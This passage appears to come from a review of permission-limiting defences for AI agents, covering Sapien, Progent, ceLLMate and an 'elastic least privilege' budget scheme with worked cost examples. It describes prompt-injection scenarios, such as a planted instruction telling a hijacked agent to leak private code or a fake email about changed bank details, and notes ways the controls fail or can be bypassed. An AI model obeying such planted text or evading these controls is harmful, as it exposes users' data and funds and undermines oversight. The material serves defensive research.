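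These advantages depend on the request being specific enough to set limits. "Pay the October invoice from Harbour Print" is specific enough, but "Sort out our supplier accounts" could mean correcting addresses, disputing charges or paying 60 overdue bills. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledged that Sapien writes a broad policy for a vague request and may then permit harmful actions. If the user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, Sapien has no basis for blocking the deletion.

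Longer tasks also weaken the protection. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, which was still about twice as many as simple lists of permitted tools did. An agent that works for hours will discover tasks the user never mentioned, and each one requires either a broad rule at the start or a new permission later.

Granting an agent new permissions is risky because legitimate and malicious requests can arrive in the same way. An email saying that the supplier has changed banks may be true, or an attacker may have written it. Surapani and colleagues warned that a manipulated request can lead the software to issue broader permissions than the user intended. Noyan's model would have the same problem if an attacker influenced the task description, but the tests didn't cover this because all of their tasks were legitimate.

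Policies can also grant too much because the available permissions are too coarse. In Noyan's test, permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. One label covered both harmless figures and confidential records, so the model couldn't allow only the harmless ones. A better model would have the same problem until someone divided the permission.

Rules against dangerous combinations are difficult for the same reason. Noyan tried removing an agent's ability to contact websites if it could also read uploaded files, since a hijacked agent might use both to leak a document. When the rule applied to everything a department was allowed to do, it blocked 28 of 90 tasks in the data and analytics department because the department had permission to read uploaded files, even though none of those tasks needed to.

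Agents that work through a screen are harder still to confine. To pay Harbour Print on the bank's website, such an agent moves a pointer, types some digits and clicks, rather than calling a "send payment" tool with an amount and an account number. A rule about clicks would be useless, because the same click could confirm a payment or close a window. Progent can't handle such actions, though Shi and colleagues suggested limiting the agent to certain parts of the screen.

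Christodorescu and colleagues described a more promising approach called ceLLMate, which checks the messages that the browser sends to the website. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser must eventually send the bank a message to make a payment. The site's developers have to explain what these messages mean, so the method works only where they cooperate. Predicting the right rules from the user's request is still a research problem.

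Coding agents have a similar weakness even when they don't operate a screen. One tool runs every shell command, so allowing or refusing the whole tool achieves little.

### Permissions that expand for a while and then end

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed "elastic least privilege" for tasks that change while under way. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others within limits set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires after a fixed time. Holding one uses up a budget that slowly refills, and the agent can return it early to conserve the budget. If the budget runs out, the agent loses every permission it has borrowed.

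The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The most important one has three parts: text from outsiders, private data, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent with all three could read a planted instruction and leak the data. If the session has involved a fraction f of the combination, and w is the total weight of the borrowed permissions, the basic price per minute is

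w / (1 − f).

In the researchers' example, a coding agent reads public bug reports, which outsiders can write, so f starts at 1/3. Permission to read the project's code has a weight of 1, so borrowing it costs 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change the code has a weight of 3 and adds the second part of the combination, which raises f to 2/3. Together the two permissions cost 4 / (1/3) = 12 units a minute.

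An agent that borrowed permission to read and change the code for 20 minutes would be charged 240 units. If it borrowed permission to read the code for six minutes, and then permission to change it for another six, it would be charged 93, including a small surcharge for the second request. It would also be able to change the code for only six minutes instead of 20.

The researchers then imagined a planted instruction telling the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The hijacked agent gains temporary access to eight private projects before its budget runs out. It can't publish anything, because the session already includes outside text and private data, and no budget allows a session to combine both with publishing. The ban continues after the agent loses access to the private projects, since it may still retain what it read.

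This avoids the problem with Noyan's combination rule, because the limit depends on what the agent has held during the session, not on everything its department may do. It would still block some honest work, such as a programmer using the agent to move private code into a public project, unless the owner approved or there was a trusted way to clean the code first. The protection also fails if the agent can use any password or program that bypasses the lending system.

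Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa illustrated the proposal with a short simulation whose settings they chose, so there is no evidence yet of how many real tasks the proposal would delay. The October test of privilege notes covers one part of it. In that test, most of the models shown a cost postponed using the broader tools more often than they avoided them, but the costs were only labels and the agents had no budget to lose.
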